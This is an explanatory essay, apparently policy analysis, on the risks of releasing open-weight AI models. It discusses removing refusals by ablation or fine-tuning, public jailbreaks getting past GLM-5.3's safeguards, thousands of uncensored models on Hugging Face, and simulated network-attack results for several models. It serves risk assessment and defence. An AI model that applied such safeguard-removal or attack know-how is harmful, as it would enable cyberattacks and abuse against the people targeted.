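The decision should also depend on how soon another developer would release an equivalent model. If that would happen in five months anyway, releasing today mostly brings the risk forward by five months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best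 closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

A model can also add risk by being cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's model, even though it is no more capable on those tasks.

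Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps suggests comparing a new model with two baselines. A comparison with last month's best open model shows what this release adds. A comparison with the open models of, say, two years ago shows how much the whole series of releases has added, which the first comparison can miss indefinitely.

### Testing the model without its refusals

A developer needs to test the model in the modified forms that attackers will use. OpenAI says in its model card that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify an open-weight model, including fine-tuning. Otherwise, refusals get scored as inability. The released version of gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

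CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that removing a model's refusals can matter more in biology than in some hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose, so removing its refusals would probably change little there. In biology, it still withheld some sensitive answers, so a modified copy may provide more than the released model did.

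CAISI tested the safeguards only with prompts, not on a version with the refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on misuse. A developer can add that test cheaply. Removing refusals by ablation cost Arditi and colleagues less than $5 for a large model, and the developer can then rerun its existing ability tests. If the first results come near a dangerous level, the developer should also test the model after harmful fine-tuning and with access to tools such as a web browser.

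### A weak and a strong model with the same weakness

Suppose an attacker can remove the refusals from two models equally easily. One is a billion-parameter chatbot that gets most general knowledge questions wrong, and the other can break into a company network. Without refusals, the first model produces rude text, simple scams and unreliable instructions, which can still hurt people. The second gives the attacker a skill that takes a human years to learn.

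The government tests of hacking ability come close to this comparison because safeguards barely hindered any of the models. The testers switched off the external safeguards on the closed American models, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

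These networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company, but the differences between models are still informative. Editing Kimi K3 to remove its refusals exposes a modest ability to attack weakly defended systems, while the same edit to an open model as strong as the best closed ones would expose a much more reliable ability. Rambhatla, a researcher quoted in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, points out that the consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful.

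The same degree of steerability can be acceptable in one release but not in another. A rule requiring every open model to resist tampering would burden the developers of thousands of weak models for little benefit, and developers of strong models could not meet it with current defences.

### How common modified models are

Modified models are easy to find. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards after modification on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), drew on 8,608 collections of modified model files. The two studies counted differently, so the figures don't show a decline. Neither figure measures the number of users, and many uploads may be different sizes or formats of the same model.

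The modifications work. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on harmful requests, such as for election disinformation and help with crimes. The modified models complied far more often than unmodified models, which answered 19.2% of the requests on average. Removing safeguards also takes less expertise than it used to. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the process became dramatically more accessible and popular within months.

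Some of these models are running on the internet, which is stronger evidence of use than an upload. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, with the safeguards removed in hundreds of cases. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use such models to power malicious services.

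### Availability is not the same as harm

An openly available model may never contribute to a serious attack, and even attackers who use AI might have succeeded without it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

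GLM-5.3 provides an early test of whether a dangerous ability leads to visible harm. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that this weakens the case for banning them. Lambert's argument is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none, because a month is short and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can't settle the question either, because they measured what the models could do in simulations, not what attackers have done with them.

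Sexual images cause harm more directly, because making one is itself the abuse. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests, which found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation. Casper and colleagues add that modified open image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer assessing an image model therefore has to count the making of these images as harm, without waiting for evidence of a later attack.

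### What developers have published

Casper and colleagues reviewed developers' reports on the ten most-downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, limited to one per organisation. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, some in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or methods of tracing copies.

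| Developer and model | Country | Data curation for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | United States | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Google, Gemma 3 | United States | One to three sentences | None reported |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | China | One to three sentences | None reported |
| DeepSeek, R1 | China | None reported | None reported |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX (image model) | Germany | One to three sentences | None reported |

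Casper and colleagues stress that developers may do work they don't publish, and the table doesn't measure the quality of the work they do report. They also note that developers have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models. A company that publishes alarming results from a tampering test makes its product look worse than a rival's untested one.

Z.ai disclosed somewhat more about its models' risks during 2026. For GLM-5.2 in June, CAISI found that the company had reported no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published scores on two hacking tests for GLM-5.3. Outsiders can use those scores to judge how capable the model is, which is the more important half of the assessment, but not how easily its safeguards can be removed.

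Anthropic supplied some of that information in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker recounts that in another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. The AI security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

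### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access to the model before publishing the weights. During the early stages, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, repair safeguards and cancel the release if the results are bad. Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments.

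Two weeks is enough to find some flaws in a model, but it is much shorter than the months that AISI's gap gives defenders to prepare. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for longer, and its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their results for GLM-5.3 also suggest that the two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards. Users could have removed even strong safeguards after the release, so a delay's lasting value comes from the flaws that other people fix in their own software.

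Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate stage called split deployment. The user runs some of the model's layers, and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Nobody can use the model without the server, so the developer can still monitor use and cut people off. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slower. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, especially if there are few of them, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes with large models.

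All these controls end when the full weights are public. A developer planning a staged release should therefore decide in advance which results would stop it from moving to the next stage.

### Tracing and removing copies

Provenance methods are meant to establish where a model came from and how people have changed it. A developer can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, in the weights. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. These methods could let researchers estimate how far a modified model has spread, and let a developer show that somebody had broken its licence.

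Current methods for tracing a model's provenance have serious limits. Common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision can make watermarks undetectable. Charting all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Investigators also need access to a model to examine it, which a criminal running a private copy won't provide. Provenance can improve the evidence for the next release decision, but it does not stop anyone from using a copy.

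A third method, proof of training, would let a developer prove mathematically that it had left certain data out. This could help outsiders trust a claim that a model never learned dangerous biology. But producing the proof takes far too much computing for models with billions of parameters.

Hosting sites can do more to limit casual misuse. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up other modified models by the same person. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. The rule is hard to apply because removing a model's refusals doesn't show that somebody designed it for attacks.

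Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded, but it makes a ready-made model harder to get for people who lack the skill or patience to edit one themselves. The site could instead keep the model available but require users to identify themselves, which would suit security researchers better than a ban.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring developers to consider modified versions of their models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce that risk. Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence this risk, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty by itself. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties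 unless they pose a systemic risk.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks at least let outsiders see whether a developer plans to test modified versions. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, by CAISI's figures, and has doubled its revenue every year since 2022. At that pace it would not exceed that threshold until 2028, although it has already released one of the most capable open models for hacking.

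### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If a few companies control the best models, they also control who may use them and for what. Seger is one of Casper's co-authors, so she does not dismiss the risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models.

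AISI, whose own research partly depends on open weights, lists more practical benefits. These include privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and not having to worry that the provider will change or withdraw it. OpenAI's model card makes a similar point about health care in poorer countries, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted model.

Others defend openness, or at least accept it, because they think restriction will fail. Lawfare published an argument in July 2026 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into securing their systems. International competition supports part of this argument, because an American developer that withholds a model cannot stop a Chinese developer from releasing an equivalent. China has embraced open weights, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable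 to manipulation and can lack oversight* say this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that defenders benefit too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also warned about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best available. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Andrew Arditi, whose research established how to remove refusal, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" and would like something between models that developers fully control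 and models with almost no restrictions.

Companies on both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and moved in 2026 to buy Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but not to dismiss them. Government testers have confirmed some of the important facts, including the narrowing gap between open and closed models.

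Restricting a model can't keep an ability out of circulation forever, but the developer of the most capable open model controls when that ability first becomes available without safeguards. A delay of a few months can prevent a good deal of harm if defenders use it well. The argument that restriction cannot work is much stronger for a model that merely matches others people can download, because withholding it would hurt legitimate users somewhat and barely hinder attackers.

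Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, which favours starting with hosted access or a staged release when tests of the modified model are inconclusive and the possible harm is severe. If the risk is hacking, the developer could delay release for as long as defenders need to fix the flaws the model can find. Waiting helps less against biological weapons because there is no equivalent of a software update, so the developer should either retrain the model without the dangerous material before release or keep the weights private.
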